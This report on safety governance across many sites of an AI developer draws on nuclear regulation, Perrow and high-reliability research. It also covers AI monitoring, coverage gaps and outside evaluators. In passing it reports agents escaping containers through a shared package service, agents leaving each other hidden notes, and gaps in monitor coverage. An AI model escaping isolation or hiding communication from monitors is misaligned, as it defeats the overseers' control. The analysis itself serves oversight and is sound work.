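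Officers also need a shared scale for grading events. The current NRC (2026) manual gives inspectors at all power reactors a single procedure for deciding whether an issue is more than minor. A developer could grade each event by how much harm it could have caused and how long it went unnoticed, and provide two or three real examples for each grade. Examples help because officers who have seen a break-in interpret "serious" differently from those who haven't.

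Joint inspections show whether officers apply the scale the same way at a real site. Two officers visit together and write down their grades separately before comparing them, much as EDF's safety engineers and shift managers do each day. The four unusual sites of the invented developer have one officer each, which makes six pairs. If a different pair did a joint inspection every two months, every pair would work together within a year.

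Two officers who always inspect together may come to agree because they have picked up the same habits, so the pairs have to rotate. Officers can also lead inspections at one another's sites without giving up their own posts. The resident officer should stay involved, because the visitor will miss things that the resident knows. If visitors keep grading a site's faults more severely than its own officer does, the central safety function should find out why.

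One argument against pressing too hard for agreement is that officers sometimes need discretion. Some NRC officials told GAO that regional discretion was a strength of their system, and the agency acknowledges in its enforcement policy that many cases need judgement. An officer may know that a fault which looks trivial on paper has come back three times after supposed repairs, but a rigid scale would force them to grade it as trivial again.

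The objection is a good argument against fixed grades, but it doesn't justify different consequences for the same grade. Officers can still grade an event higher or lower than the examples suggest if they record their reasons and someone at the centre reviews every serious case. Once the grade is settled, the common plan should determine the consequences.

### From finding to proof of repair

A corrective action is whatever a site must do to remove a fault and keep it from returning. Somebody has to track it from the finding to proof of repair, which can be hard. GAO had great difficulty following individual NRC findings to their resolution. About 95% of the findings it reviewed had no case number, and the agency kept findings and enforcement actions in separate, unlinked databases.

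The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the NRC's Nuclear Power Reactor Inspection Issue Screening* (2021) concluded that staff screened issues in line with the guidance. But of 142 violations in one enforcement category, staff had recorded 50 incorrectly in the tracking system. Thirteen did not belong in the category, and others lacked a source or an identification number. The errors persisted for years in a system that managers relied on to check whether inspectors were consistent.

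A developer should therefore give each finding a single number that it keeps until it is closed. The finding's entry needs an owner, a deadline, the test that will prove the repair, and a list of other sites that might have the same fault. Someone other than the owner should close the entry. The entry for the log monitor that skipped large files would stay open until all twenty other sites had passed the test with an oversized file, even if the first site repaired its own copy in ten minutes.

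The central safety function can then report overdue actions to the board by severity and type of site. The total number of open actions is less useful, since a site may have 40 because its officer is energetic, or none because its officer records nothing.

The NRC also gives plants a reason to look for their own faults. If a plant finds a low-risk problem and is already correcting it, the NRC doesn't count the finding when it assesses the plant's performance. The NRC gives this credit less readily for a problem that becomes obvious without a search, such as a pool of oil on the floor beside a generator. An AI developer could make the same distinction. A team that finds an agent's hidden message board by searching for it deserves more credit than a team that finds it only because the agents crashed a shared server.

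### An escalation ladder

An escalation ladder sets out in advance how the consequences grow if a fault is serious or a site fails to correct it. The NRC sorts reactors into five performance categories and inspects those in lower-performing categories more. Its regional offices reviewed plants every six months at the time of GAO's study. When the same broad weakness appeared in two consecutive reviews, the regional office could ask the company to respond in writing or explain itself at a public meeting. After a third consecutive review with the same weakness, it would typically ask for an independent assessment of the plant's safety culture. If the weakness persisted, the office could consult headquarters about measures outside the normal scheme.

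A year passed between the first warning and the request for an independent assessment. An AI developer may train and replace several models in that time, so it needs a much faster ladder. The one below would suit the invented developer.

| Step | What triggers it | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A minor finding | The site corrects it within 14 days, and the site safety officer tests the correction |
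| 2 | A missed deadline, or the same finding again within 90 days | The site manager explains in writing, and an officer from another site inspects |
| 3 | A second missed deadline, or any finding that could have let an agent cross a boundary | Workloads of the affected type stop at that site until the central safety function accepts the test results |
| 4 | Step 3 twice within a year | The chief executive and the board's safety committee decide whether the site may run such workloads at all |

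A serious finding goes straight to the third step, because starting with a letter would be dangerous. The lower steps are for sites that let small faults accumulate.

The same step can cost one site far more than another. Stopping a large training run may idle $5 million of computing a day, while a partner region might send its customers' requests elsewhere at little cost. The research lead at the training campus will probably call this unfair, but the stop is meant to limit a danger rather than punish the site, and the run's expense doesn't reduce that danger. Pressure to relax the third step will be strongest at the training campus, where an exception could do the most harm, which is a good reason to agree on the ladder before anyone needs it.

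### Rules that software applies

Most of these remedies exist because human inspectors are few and their judgments differ. A developer can also write some rules into the software that starts AI workloads. For example, the software can block any workload that has tools but no working monitor. Such a rule applies equally at every site that uses the software, at any hour, and doesn't depend on a manager's agreement.

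OpenAI is moving toward more consistent internet restrictions. Before July 2026, the rules in its research containers varied by workload, with some meant to have no internet access and others allowed limited browsing. A strict setting on one workload gave little protection, because many containers shared Artifactory, a package service with a flaw that let agents get out. OpenAI now uses technical controls to deny internet access to high-risk workloads, and has separate network controls at the sandbox and the cluster. Other workloads need case-by-case approval to fetch live web pages.

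OpenAI is setting up a "common monitoring baseline" for all its research environments. The baseline records permission use, network traffic and the commands that create or change workloads. Without it, an officer investigating two clusters might find detailed network records at one and nothing comparable at the other. The company is also adding automated probes that regularly test whether the controls work, and tripwires, which are decoys that no legitimate workload should touch.

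With automated probes, a developer could test every site it controls every day, instead of five sites a year. Human visits are still necessary because a probe tests only what its programmer thought of. It will not detect that researchers have started sharing a password, or that an engineer silences alerts at weekends. Partner regions may not accept the developer's probes, so sampling will remain important there.

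### OpenAI's monitoring before and after July 2026

Network records show where an agent connected but often not why, so OpenAI also monitors its models' written reasoning. OpenAI's technical report says this monitoring earlier focused on internal coding rather than research workloads, while its August post also includes frontier training runs. Both accounts are consistent with a monitoring gap in evaluations with tools, where the Hugging Face attack began.

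| Workload | Before July 2026 | Under the August 2026 rules |
|---|---|---|
| Internal coding agents on frontier models | Main focus | Still monitored, with expanded coverage |
| Reinforcement learning with tools | Focus on frontier runs; not all covered | Required for models at Sol's level or above |
| Evaluations with tools | Not all covered | Required for models at Sol's level or above |
| Any other use of Astra with tools | No specific requirement | Required since OpenAI judged in early August that Astra might be Critical |
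| Research with tools on weaker models | Not all covered | Not required, though OpenAI aims to cover all workloads with tools |

The last row shows the main remaining gap. A cheaper, specialised model might be weaker than Sol overall but still be good at breaking into computers. OpenAI partly addresses this by applying its strictest security safeguards to all cyber-related workloads, whichever model they use, but these workloads still need monitoring in case their isolation fails.

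The new system works in stages to limit the computing it needs. Small detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word) it generates. They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use more computing to examine the reasoning, the tool use and the sequence of events. OpenAI estimates that the whole system uses roughly 20% as much computing as the inference it monitors, although this varies considerably between workloads. The increase in the company's total computing is smaller. If monitored inference made up 30% of that total, the monitors would add about 6%.

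A 20% increase in compute for monitoring is still a lot for a research team. A team with a fixed allowance of 1,000 chips that had to run its own monitoring on them could use only about 833 for its research (1,000 ÷ 1.2). It would have a reason to describe its model as slightly weaker than Sol, or to argue that a search function is not a tool. A developer can remove much of this temptation by supplying the chips for monitoring from a central pool and having someone outside the team classify the workload.

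Wide coverage can also hide weak monitors. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes gaps in monitoring at leading developers. Their systems caught many instances of harmful behaviour but varied in quality and could be disabled or fooled.

To measure coverage, a developer needs a list of workloads from a source other than the monitor, which has no record of the ones it missed. The scheduler, the software that assigns chips to jobs, can provide one. If it shows 10,000 jobs with tools in a month and the monitor has records of 9,400, coverage is 94%, and someone has to explain the other 600. They may be harmless tests that lasted a few seconds. But if 500 of them ran on the same cluster, the site that runs it probably has the weakest coverage.

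## How much should be decided centrally

When a developer builds a rule into software, the rule reaches every site at once, and so does any mistake in it. Letting each site write its own rules avoids that danger, but a company with 25 sites then has 25 chances to get a rule wrong. Sociologists and engineers have argued about this choice since the accident at Three Mile Island, and the US government had a ten-year dispute over it at its nuclear weapons sites.

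### Perrow's dilemma

The sociologist Charles Perrow studied Three Mile Island and concluded that some technologies will have accidents however hard people try to prevent them. In *Normal Accidents*, he describes two properties that make a system prone to such accidents. In a tightly coupled system, a fault in one part quickly affects others because there is little slack and steps cannot be delayed. In an interactively complex system, the parts affect one another in ways that the designers did not plan and the operators cannot easily see.

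A system can be complex or tightly coupled without being both. A dam is tightly coupled but simple, since a breach spreads at once and everyone can see what went wrong. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since a colleague can take an absent teacher's class. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled. The accident at Three Mile Island involved four failures, and staff could easily have handled any one of them on its own.

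The dilemma about central control has four premises:

1. In a tightly coupled system, faults spread fast and only the top of the organisation has a complete view, so decisions should be central.
2. In a complex system, small faults combine in surprising ways that only the people close to them can understand, so decisions should be local.
3. Some dangerous systems are both tightly coupled and complex.
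4. An organisation can hardly be centralised and decentralised at the same time.

If all four are true, no division of authority suits the most dangerous systems. Perrow found that organisations running them usually erred towards central control, because designers and managers tend to prefer it. The only clear solution was to redesign the technology on a large scale and accept lower efficiency.

The fourth premise is the weakest, because an organisation makes thousands of decisions and can centralise some of them without centralising the rest. The dilemma is hard to escape only when a single decision needs both a fast response across the whole system and close local knowledge, as in the first minutes of an unfamiliar emergency.

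The second premise also needs some qualification, because people can misread the information they get from being close to a fault. The operators at Three Mile Island were as close as anyone could be, but they followed their training and made the fault worse. According to Perrow, the whole core might have melted without the insight of someone who arrived about two hours into the accident.

### The high-reliability reply

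In the mid-1980s a group at the University of California, Berkeley, began studying organisations that seemed to do dangerous work safely. Karlene Roberts recalls in *Advancing Organizational Reliability* that she, Todd La Porte and Gene Rochlin were the first members, and that Karl Weick soon joined them. The group studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control, among others, and called them high-reliability organisations.

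They answer Perrow by denying the fourth premise. An organisation can train its members so thoroughly, and give them such similar values, that people in different places respond to a crisis the same way without waiting for orders. Weick (1987), in *Organizational culture as a source of high reliability*, recommended better communication between individuals and appropriate delegation, with examples from air traffic control and NASA. On this view, the centre decides in advance what people should look for and care about, and the people present decide what to do. The chain of command stays in place, but on an aircraft carrier, for example, even the lowest-ranking sailor can call off a landing.

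For an AI developer, this would mean that if two engineers on different clusters each discovered at two in the morning that agents were leaving each other notes, they would respond in much the same way, even if neither had seen it before.

### What Sagan and Leveson objected to

Scott Sagan, a political scientist, examined accidents and near misses with US nuclear weapons and compared each with the two theories. In Perrow's summary, Sagan found that the high-reliability theory fell short for two main reasons. People in a confusing situation can take in only part of it, whatever their training. Groups inside an organisation also have their own interests. In the nuclear forces, these interests made training ineffective, often prevented people from learning from accidents, and sometimes led them to draw harmful lessons. Sagan later argued that backup safety devices may do more harm than good.

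This is a serious problem for any plan that relies on shared values, because a research team with a release date and a safety team may have had the same training and still want different things. Sagan's cases are less useful for judging how likely accidents are. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009), in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, observe that the same near misses could show either how lucky the United States was or how well its defences worked, since no nuclear weapon had detonated by accident in more than 60 years.

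Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, and her colleagues think both schools misjudge the systems they discuss. The high-reliability researchers chose organisations that are neither very complex nor tightly coupled. Air traffic control is safe largely because its designers divided the sky into sectors, limited the handovers between them and kept aircraft far enough apart for a controller to correct a mistake. The aircraft carriers they studied were on peacetime exercises and could delay or divert planes.

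The people in those organisations also understood their technology almost completely. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) contrasts this with the space shuttle, which at any time had over 3,000 waivers for its 4,000 or so most critical components. An AI developer that cannot fully explain why its agents built a message board is in a position much closer to the shuttle programme's than to an aircraft carrier's. Evidence from carriers is therefore a weak reason to expect that training alone will coordinate the developer's sites.

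Dulac and colleagues also point out that a sailor may abort a landing but may not start one. Local decisions are more dangerous when they interact. Their example is the ferry accident at Zeebrugge, in Belgium, where the people responsible for the ship's design, the harbour, the cargo, the passengers and the timetable each made decisions that could seem reasonable to them, without knowing how these affected the others.

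Leveson and colleagues' argument against Perrow is probably the most practical point in the debate. They argue that engineers choose how tightly to couple a system. Nuclear reactions have fixed properties, but reactor designs differ, and designers can often get the same result with fewer links if they accept some loss of efficiency.

Before a developer decides who should control its linked sites, it can ask whether the sites need to be linked. If OpenAI had given each research cluster its own copy of the package service that agents took over in July 2026, the copies would have cost more to maintain and had the same flaw, but the agents would have had to break into each one.

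### The Department of Energy delegates

The US Department of Energy owns the sites that make and maintain the country's nuclear weapons, and hires contractors to run them. In the early 2000s the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which manages the Department's weapons programme, proposed to move responsibility for safety oversight from headquarters to its field offices and the contractors. Its reasoning was close to Perrow's second premise, that the people nearest the work know its hazards best. NNSA's head had already ended routine headquarters reviews at the sites, and complained of confused accountability and "pervasive micro-management".

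Headquarters deserved some of that criticism. *Safety Management of Complex, High-Hazard Organizations* (Matthews, McConnell and DiNunno, 2004) describes how the Department sent "tiger teams" of auditors to its sites in the late 1980s. Oversight was frequent but disorganised, contractors struggled with changing requirements, and productivity fell sharply. Risks fell too, partly because the sites were doing less work.

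The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, an independent federal body that advises the Department but does not regulate it, held eight public hearings on the proposal and heard from Naval Reactors, the NRC and the Columbia investigators. In *Recommendation 2004-1 to the Secretary of Energy* (2004), the Board warned that delegation could lead to inconsistent safety decisions and leave senior managers with too little technical knowledge to notice. The Board also worried about the growing emphasis on productivity.

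One of its examples supports the other side almost as well. At Rocky Flats, a former weapons plant, a fire broke out in a glovebox, a sealed cabinet for handling radioactive material. The clean-up crew had used a generic procedure instead of one written for the specific hazards. Better oversight might have caught this, but the crew also needed a procedure that fitted its job.

The stronger case is in the report by Matthews and colleagues, which the Board published that December. They identified what would have to be true for delegation to work:

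- **Each site has a competent manager with enough expert staff.** All the site managers had said they had enough people, but NNSA then had to add staff at two sites, Pantex and Los Alamos.
- **Sites differ so much that local solutions beat common rules.** The worst accidents, such as an accidental nuclear chain reaction, can start in the same ways at any site.
- **The field offices have tested procedures for their new duties.** Headquarters should ask for evidence of this before it delegates anything.
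- **Contractors assess themselves rigorously, so fewer overseers are needed.** The Department's own head of independent oversight testified that most contractors' programmes were not yet good enough.

These are good tests for any company that wants to delegate safety decisions. But the argument about common causes is incomplete, because a bad common rule exposes every site, as Dugway's procedure would have done at the other anthrax laboratories.

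Matthews and colleagues admired the US Navy's SUBSAFE programme. In April 1963 the submarine USS Thresher sank during deep-diving trials with 129 people on board, probably after a leak in the engine room. Investigators found that the Navy had treated the standards for the reactor systems as mandatory and those for the rest of the ship as goals. Under SUBSAFE, a central technical authority sets the requirements for preventing and surviving floods, separate staff audit compliance, and line managers do the work. No line manager can waive a requirement alone. The Navy lost another nuclear submarine, USS Scorpion, in 1968, but it had not received all the SUBSAFE upgrades. By 2004 the Navy had operated more than 100 nuclear submarines without a further loss.

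Two sinkings are too few to measure the programme's effect, and submarine design improved in other ways. Still, SUBSAFE shows that a central authority can control requirements and waivers for decades while leaving daily work to others.

### The central technical authorities

The Board wanted the Department to delegate only where there was proof that the field offices had the necessary skills. It also wanted a central, technically competent authority over nuclear safety requirements and waivers.

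The Department of Energy accepted the recommendation in July 2004. Its plan, sent in a letter that December, promised central technical authorities "with a strong and active role in assuring safety". The Department set up one for NNSA and another for its energy, science and environmental work. According to the chronology in the Department's *Recommendation 2004-1, Oversight of Complex, High-Hazard Nuclear Operations*, NNSA reported that its authority was fully in place in January 2007, and the other followed in October, more than three years after the Board's recommendation.

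According to a 2007 Department of Energy summary, a central authority had to agree to the nuclear safety requirements in contracts, to exemptions from them, and to the adoption or revision of the requirements. NASA's technical specialists give or withhold consent in a similar way. Field offices could approve the safety analyses for their own facilities, but department rules barred them from delegating that power below their most senior officer or deputy without the central authority's agreement.

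It is harder to tell whether the authorities were independent. By 2012 the director of the Department's Office of Science, which funds research laboratories, was also that office's central technical authority, according to the DOE Office of Science's *Interfacing with the Central Technical Authority and the Chief of Nuclear Safety* (2012). The director was therefore responsible for both the research and the rules that might slow it, although a chief of nuclear safety gave expert help. SUBSAFE's authority, by contrast, sits outside the line organisation.

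The role also depended on who was in office. The Department reaffirmed the authorities' duties in July 2011 because its leadership had changed, according to *Roles and Responsibilities for the Central Technical Authority* (Poneman, 2011). The director of Naval Reactors serves a fixed eight-year term, so there is less need to reaffirm that position's duties.

The Board closed its recommendation on 1 May 2014, almost ten years after issuing it. The closing letter from the Board's then chairman (Winokur, 2014) noted that the Department had still not finished verifying its ability to oversee safety. It also cited recent shortcomings in federal oversight at Los Alamos and the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, an underground store for nuclear waste. The authorities had become part of the Department's routine, but nobody had shown that they made its sites safer. An AI developer that copies the idea should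 decide at the start what it will measure, such as how many exceptions the centre refuses and how often its inspectors find sites breaking the common rules.

### When reactors changed owners

Commercial reactors provide better data on what happens when sites change owners. Starting in the late 1990s, electricity companies sold almost half of the 103 US reactors to independent producers, which sold power at market prices. Ownership became more concentrated, and by 2012 the three largest companies controlled a third of the country's nuclear capacity (Davis and Wolfram, 2012, *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency*). Many people feared that the new owners would cut corners.

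Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, tested this by comparing changes in safety at reactors that were sold and reactors that were not. Suppose, with invented numbers, that unsafe events fell from 10 to 6 a year at the sold plants and from 10 to 8 at the others. Hausman would treat the fall of two at the unsold plants as the national trend, and the additional fall of two at the sold plants as the effect of the sale. The comparison is fair only if both groups would otherwise have followed the same trend, so Hausman also accounted for differences such as size and technology.

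Safety did not get worse after the sales, and it may have improved. In a summary of the study, Hausman reports fewer malfunctions that forced unplanned power changes, fewer fires, fewer serious enforcement actions and lower radiation doses for workers. The individual estimates are imprecise because such events are rare. The sold plants also produced more electricity, which could have given them more opportunities for accidents. Davis and Wolfram associate deregulation and consolidation with a 10% rise in operating performance, mostly from shorter shutdowns.

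Hausman's explanation is that an idle reactor costs its owner a lot of money when power sells at market prices, so the new owners had good reason to maintain their plants. This explanation depends on a regulator that can close an unsafe plant, and it might not hold for a plant that is about to close anyway.

The size of the improvement is in dispute. In *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, Lei and Tsai (2019) repeated the analysis for emergency shutdowns after correcting what they considered problems with the data and methods. The effect became much smaller and less statistically significant, and it was no longer significant when they excluded 2008 and 2009. Their result weakens the claim that the sales made reactors safer, but doesn't suggest that the sales made them more dangerous.

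The study offers a company with many sites mild reassurance about common ownership but little evidence about central control. The sales changed the owner, the price of power and often the size of the fleet at the same time, and a large owner may still leave most decisions to its plants. Counts of small events can also miss the worst danger. Regulators considered Davis-Besse the best performer in its region until workers found the hole in its reactor lid. If a fleet's owner had copied a weakness to all its plants, it could stay out of the figures for years and then affect several plants at once.

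### Twenty-five small risks or one large one

Suppose each of the invented developer's 25 sites writes its own rule against some hazard, and each rule independently has a 2% chance of failing in a year. The chance of at least one failure is again 40%. If the centre instead writes one rule for all the sites, also with a 2% chance of failing, the chance of any failure is 2%, but a failure would affect all 25 sites.

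| Result in one year | 25 separate rules | One central rule |
|---|---|---|
| No site fails | 60% | 98% |
| Exactly one site fails | 31% | 0% |
| Between 2 and 24 sites fail | 9% | 0% |
| All 25 sites fail | Practically 0% | 2% |
| Average number of failed sites | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The average number of failed sites is 0.5 (25 × 2%) either way, so the choice depends on how the damage grows with the number of failed sites.

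Suppose one failed site costs $10 million. If 25 sites failing at once cost 25 times as much, or $250 million, both arrangements cost an average of $5 million a year, and the developer can choose between them on other grounds.

Some failures do more damage when they happen at the same time. If every region goes down, customers have nowhere else to go, and the people who would have helped one site are busy at their own. If the total damage is $1 billion, the central rule costs an average of $20 million a year, four times as much as separate rules. It would be better only if the centre could get its chance of failure below 0.5% a year. That may be possible, since the centre can put its best engineers on one rule instead of spreading them over 25.

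With other hazards, a single failure does nearly all the damage. For example, a thief needs to steal a model's weights only once. If the theft costs $1 billion whether one site fails or all of them do, losses average about $400 million a year under separate rules and $20 million under the central rule. So the case for strict central rules on weights is very strong, even though a mistake in them would expose every site.

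Separate rules are also less independent than they look, because sites copy one another, buy the same software and run the same model. Suppose half of each site's 2% risk comes from a flaw that all 25 share. The chance of at least one failure falls from 40% to 23%, but the chance that all the sites fail together rises to 1%. That is half the chance under a central rule, and the developer would believe it had avoided this risk.

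Backups have the same weakness. Dulac and colleagues describe an airliner that lost oil pressure in all three engines because mechanics had left the same small seal off each one. Having three engines protects an aircraft well when a part wears out in one of them, but it gives little protection when mechanics make the same mistake on all three.

A developer can reduce the danger by combining a central safeguard with a local one of a different kind. Suppose the centre runs a monitor covering 25 sites, each site builds its own network isolation, and an agent can escape only where both fail. If each safeguard has a 2% chance of failing and all failures are independent, there is about a 40% chance that isolation fails at one or more sites, and about a 0.8% chance (0.02 × 0.40) that the monitor fails as well. Two safeguards cost more than one, and exempting a site from either removes the benefit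 there.

It also helps to introduce a new central rule in stages. If five sites install a new version of the monitor a week before the others, a fault that appears within days affects five sites instead of 25. A staged rollout does little against a flaw that stays hidden until an agent finds it, and an urgent repair may not be able to wait a week.

### Dividing the decisions at an AI developer

AI developers' sites are tightly linked, since they run copies of the same models, share services and give agents passwords that work in several places. The complexity of their work varies more. A partner region answers customers in much the same way every day, whereas agents on a research cluster do things that nobody planned. Perrow's dilemma is therefore most serious at the invented developer's four unusual sites, and the 21 partner regions can mostly follow central rules.

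The arguments support central control where one site's mistake harms the others. The centre should decide who may copy weights, which models count as dangerous, how shared services and passwords work, and whether to grant a site an exception. A model that the centre has stopped at every site should restart only with the centre's approval.

Local staff should be able to stop a workload, investigate odd behaviour, limit who enters the site and give an agent fewer permissions than the common plan allows. They should also add their own tests of the site's isolation to the common ones, because they know which shortcuts people there take. Matthews and colleagues recommend a similar division for nuclear work, in which a central authority controls standards and waivers, but people on the scene can take over safety decisions when something unexpected happens.

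The sailor's one-way authority is a good model for most of these local powers. A site may make a rule stricter on its own but needs the centre's consent to relax it. Even a stricter rule can cause trouble. For example, a site that cuts its network connections to contain an agent might also cut off the logs that the central monitor needs. Officers should be free to act before consulting the centre, but they should tell it at once, and the developer should give the logs a separate route.

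Whether every site should use the same monitor depends partly on how good the alternative is. Suppose 25 sites share a monitor that fails 2% of the time, and 12 of them switch to one that fails 4% of the time. If the two monitors fail independently, the chance that all 25 sites lose monitoring together falls from 2% to 0.08% (0.02 × 0.04), but the average number of failed sites rises from 0.5 to 0.74. A developer that mainly fears a coordinated attack by agents at many sites might accept this, while one that fears a single theft of its weights probably should not. Nobody has good estimates of these failure rates, and two monitors built on similar models may well have the same blind spots.

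It is also unclear who should take charge in the first minutes of an emergency that nobody has seen before. Central staff can see several sites, and local staff can see what the agents are doing, but either group may misunderstand what is happening. A rule that stops the workload after 30 minutes of doubt removes part of the problem, because staff can pause a workload without understanding what went wrong. They would still have to decide whether to stop the other 24 sites. Regular drills would probably help, as the high-reliability researchers would expect, but aircraft carrier crews have had decades to practise with equipment that changes slowly, while an AI developer may have a new model before its staff have finished practising with the old one.

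## Who checks the central safety function

Central control over weights, thresholds and exceptions gives a few people at head office great influence over a developer's safety. The central safety function can notice when a site safety officer does poor work and send a replacement. Site officers may well be the first to notice poor work by the central function, but its head controls their pay and promotion.

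Senior managers can capture the central safety function. They seldom need to give an explicit order if the chief executive appoints its head and wants a release by a set date. They can also leave it short of people or chips. Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's Superalignment team, wrote after resigning in May 2024 that the team had been "struggling" for computing resources, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI creates committee to monitor safety of its artificial intelligence models* (2024). Even an independent, well-funded function can be wrong, and every site that follows its plan will repeat the error.

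Directors can tell whether the central safety function is short of money or staff by reading its budget and list of vacancies. A mistaken threshold is harder to find because the paperwork will be in order, so somebody has to test the models and safeguards. To guard against capture, a company needs a checker whom the chief executive can't appoint or dismiss.

Adding more checkers helps much less if they all rely on the central safety function's account. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of three checkers would spot a fault half the time from the raw records. If they worked independently, all three would miss it 12.5% of the time (0.5³). If they instead read a summary from the central function that omits the fault 40% of the time, all three would miss it 47.5% of the time (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.125). Each checker therefore needs some evidence directly from the sites.

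### The board's safety committee

The board is the closest body to the safety function that can check it and has authority over the chief executive. OpenAI's board set up a safety committee in May 2024, shortly after Leike left. The Irish Times lists its members as three directors and six employees, including the chief executive, Sam Altman. Two thirds of the committee therefore worked for the company whose safeguards it was reviewing. In September 2024, OpenAI turned it into a committee of directors without Altman, chaired by Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, and gave it the power to delay a release.

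The committee's checks have to cover OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, because the group advises management. According to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*, a spokesperson said in 2025 that OpenAI had placed all its safety governance under the group, whose leaders serve one-year terms to combine continuity with fresh perspectives. Rotation makes it harder for a chair to grow too comfortable with management, but a chair who will soon need another job in the company has a reason to avoid offending a future boss. Two heads of OpenAI's Preparedness team, which tracked catastrophic risks, also left the role in less than a year.

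A board has authority over every site the company runs, but directors meet only occasionally and mostly know only what managers tell them. They can learn more by reading the register of approved exceptions themselves and speaking privately with a few site safety officers each quarter. Directors have no right to enter a partner's data centre, but before the company signs the contract, they can insist that it include the right to audit.

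### Internal audit

*Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) proposes giving the board its own investigators. They would be the third line of the three lines model and would usually report through the board's audit committee. Their role would differ from that of a researcher who tests a colleague's model, which is also useful.

Schuett argues that the risks are difficult to manage because dangerous abilities can appear unpredictably and go unnoticed, and because developers struggle to prevent harm from a model once they have released it. Developers also do not seem to follow other industries' best practices for governing risk. Internal auditors could find practices that don't work, give directors a more accurate picture of the danger, and receive reports from whistleblowers.

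At OpenAI, for example, internal auditors could check whether the team that tests Astra's ability to break into a network had enough people, whether managers acted on the team's results, and what happened after each of the last 20 alerts that should have triggered the 30-minute rule. The auditors would not need to repeat the tests.

Schuett cites studies from other industries that associate internal audit with stronger controls, better fraud prevention and lower perceived risk. These findings are moderately encouraging, but well-run companies may be more likely to have good auditors in the first place. Schuett found no earlier study of the benefits and limits of internal audit at frontier AI developers.

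Schuett concedes that audits add friction, that senior management can capture the auditors, and that the benefits depend on individuals who can recognise an ineffective practice. The last problem is probably the worst for an AI developer, since an auditor trained in accounting may be no better than an outside certifier at judging whether an isolation test is hard enough. The company could lend experienced engineers to the audit team for a few months at a time, as long as those engineers do not audit their own projects. To limit capture, the board's committee should appoint the head of audit and set that person's pay.

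A stock-market listing doesn't guarantee this kind of audit. The New York Stock Exchange requires listed companies to have an internal audit function, but a company's internal auditors may spend nearly all their time on revenue and invoices.

Internal auditors have the best access of any checker below the board. As employees, they can enter the training campuses, the evaluation cluster and the environment for internal agents without weeks of negotiation over trade secrets. In the invented developer's 21 partner regions, however, they have only the access the contract grants, and may have to rely on the partner's own reports.

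### Reviews by other companies

Internal auditors share an employer with the people they audit, so nuclear operators also invite outside reviewers. The World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) runs corporate peer reviews, which examine how decisions at a member's headquarters affect nuclear safety across the company. A plant review might find that maintenance is late, while a corporate review could trace the delay to a hiring freeze that affects every plant. After the Fukushima accident, WANO moved towards a peer review every four years, with a follow-up after two.

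The IAEA has offered corporate reviews since 2013, extending the plant reviews done by its Operational Safety Review Teams (OSART). Its *Corporate OSART Guidelines* (2022) describe reviews of the central functions that affect plant safety, including senior management, staffing, purchasing and emergency preparedness. The team also reviews the company's own independent oversight of its plants.

The reviewers read documents, interview staff and visit one or more sites, where they can see whether a head-office policy works in practice. They compare what they find with the IAEA's safety standards. On a follow-up mission, they judge whether the company has resolved each issue, made satisfactory progress or done too little. A government has to request the mission, so the companies that most need one may never receive it.

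WANO keeps its review reports confidential. The IAEA sends its reports to the host government and normally releases them after 90 days unless that government objects. Confidentiality makes managers more willing to discuss embarrassing problems, but people living near the plant can't tell whether the company fixed them.

OpenAI and Anthropic tried a much smaller exchange in the summer of 2025. Each ran its internal safety tests on the other's publicly released models, and both published their results, as OpenAI reported that August. Such tests can reveal a weakness in a model, but they could not have shown either company that the other's safety team was short of staff or that one of its research clusters had no working monitor.

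A corporate peer review of an AI developer would reveal much more, including secrets that rivals would want. The developers could recruit some reviewers from banks, nuclear companies and cybersecurity firms, and technical specialists from people who have left the industry. They would also need more frequent reviews. On WANO's timetable, a developer first reviewed in December 2022, days after the launch of ChatGPT, would be due for its second review now. Reviewing partner regions would remain difficult because Amazon, Google and Microsoft build competing models and may not want other developers' reviewers inside their clouds.

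### Outsiders inside OpenAI

OpenAI says it has supported outside tests of early model versions before release since GPT-4. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face attack, because that problem arose much earlier in development. Such tests also miss the procedures around the model, such as whether monitors cover all its uses and how staff respond to a warning. The central safety function is largely responsible for those procedures, so this is a good argument for letting evaluators work inside the company.

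In one of the first outside checks, two researchers from METR and one from another nonprofit spent six days over three visits investigating the Hugging Face attack, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'.

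METR and Redwood Research also each sent one researcher to study OpenAI's monitoring between 21 July and 11 August. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI staff accompanied the researchers on site and that they worked on company devices that never left the premises. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the public got only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators could not independently disclose the redactions. AI companies reasonably fear that evaluators will take proprietary information to rivals, but readers who don't know what was left out can't judge how much it matters.

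On 12 September Altman promised outside evaluators "employee-like access", after Anthropic made a similar pledge. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) welcomed the commitments but warned that they might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if their findings had little influence on the companies' decisions.

### Three dismissals

About three weeks after Altman's promise, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

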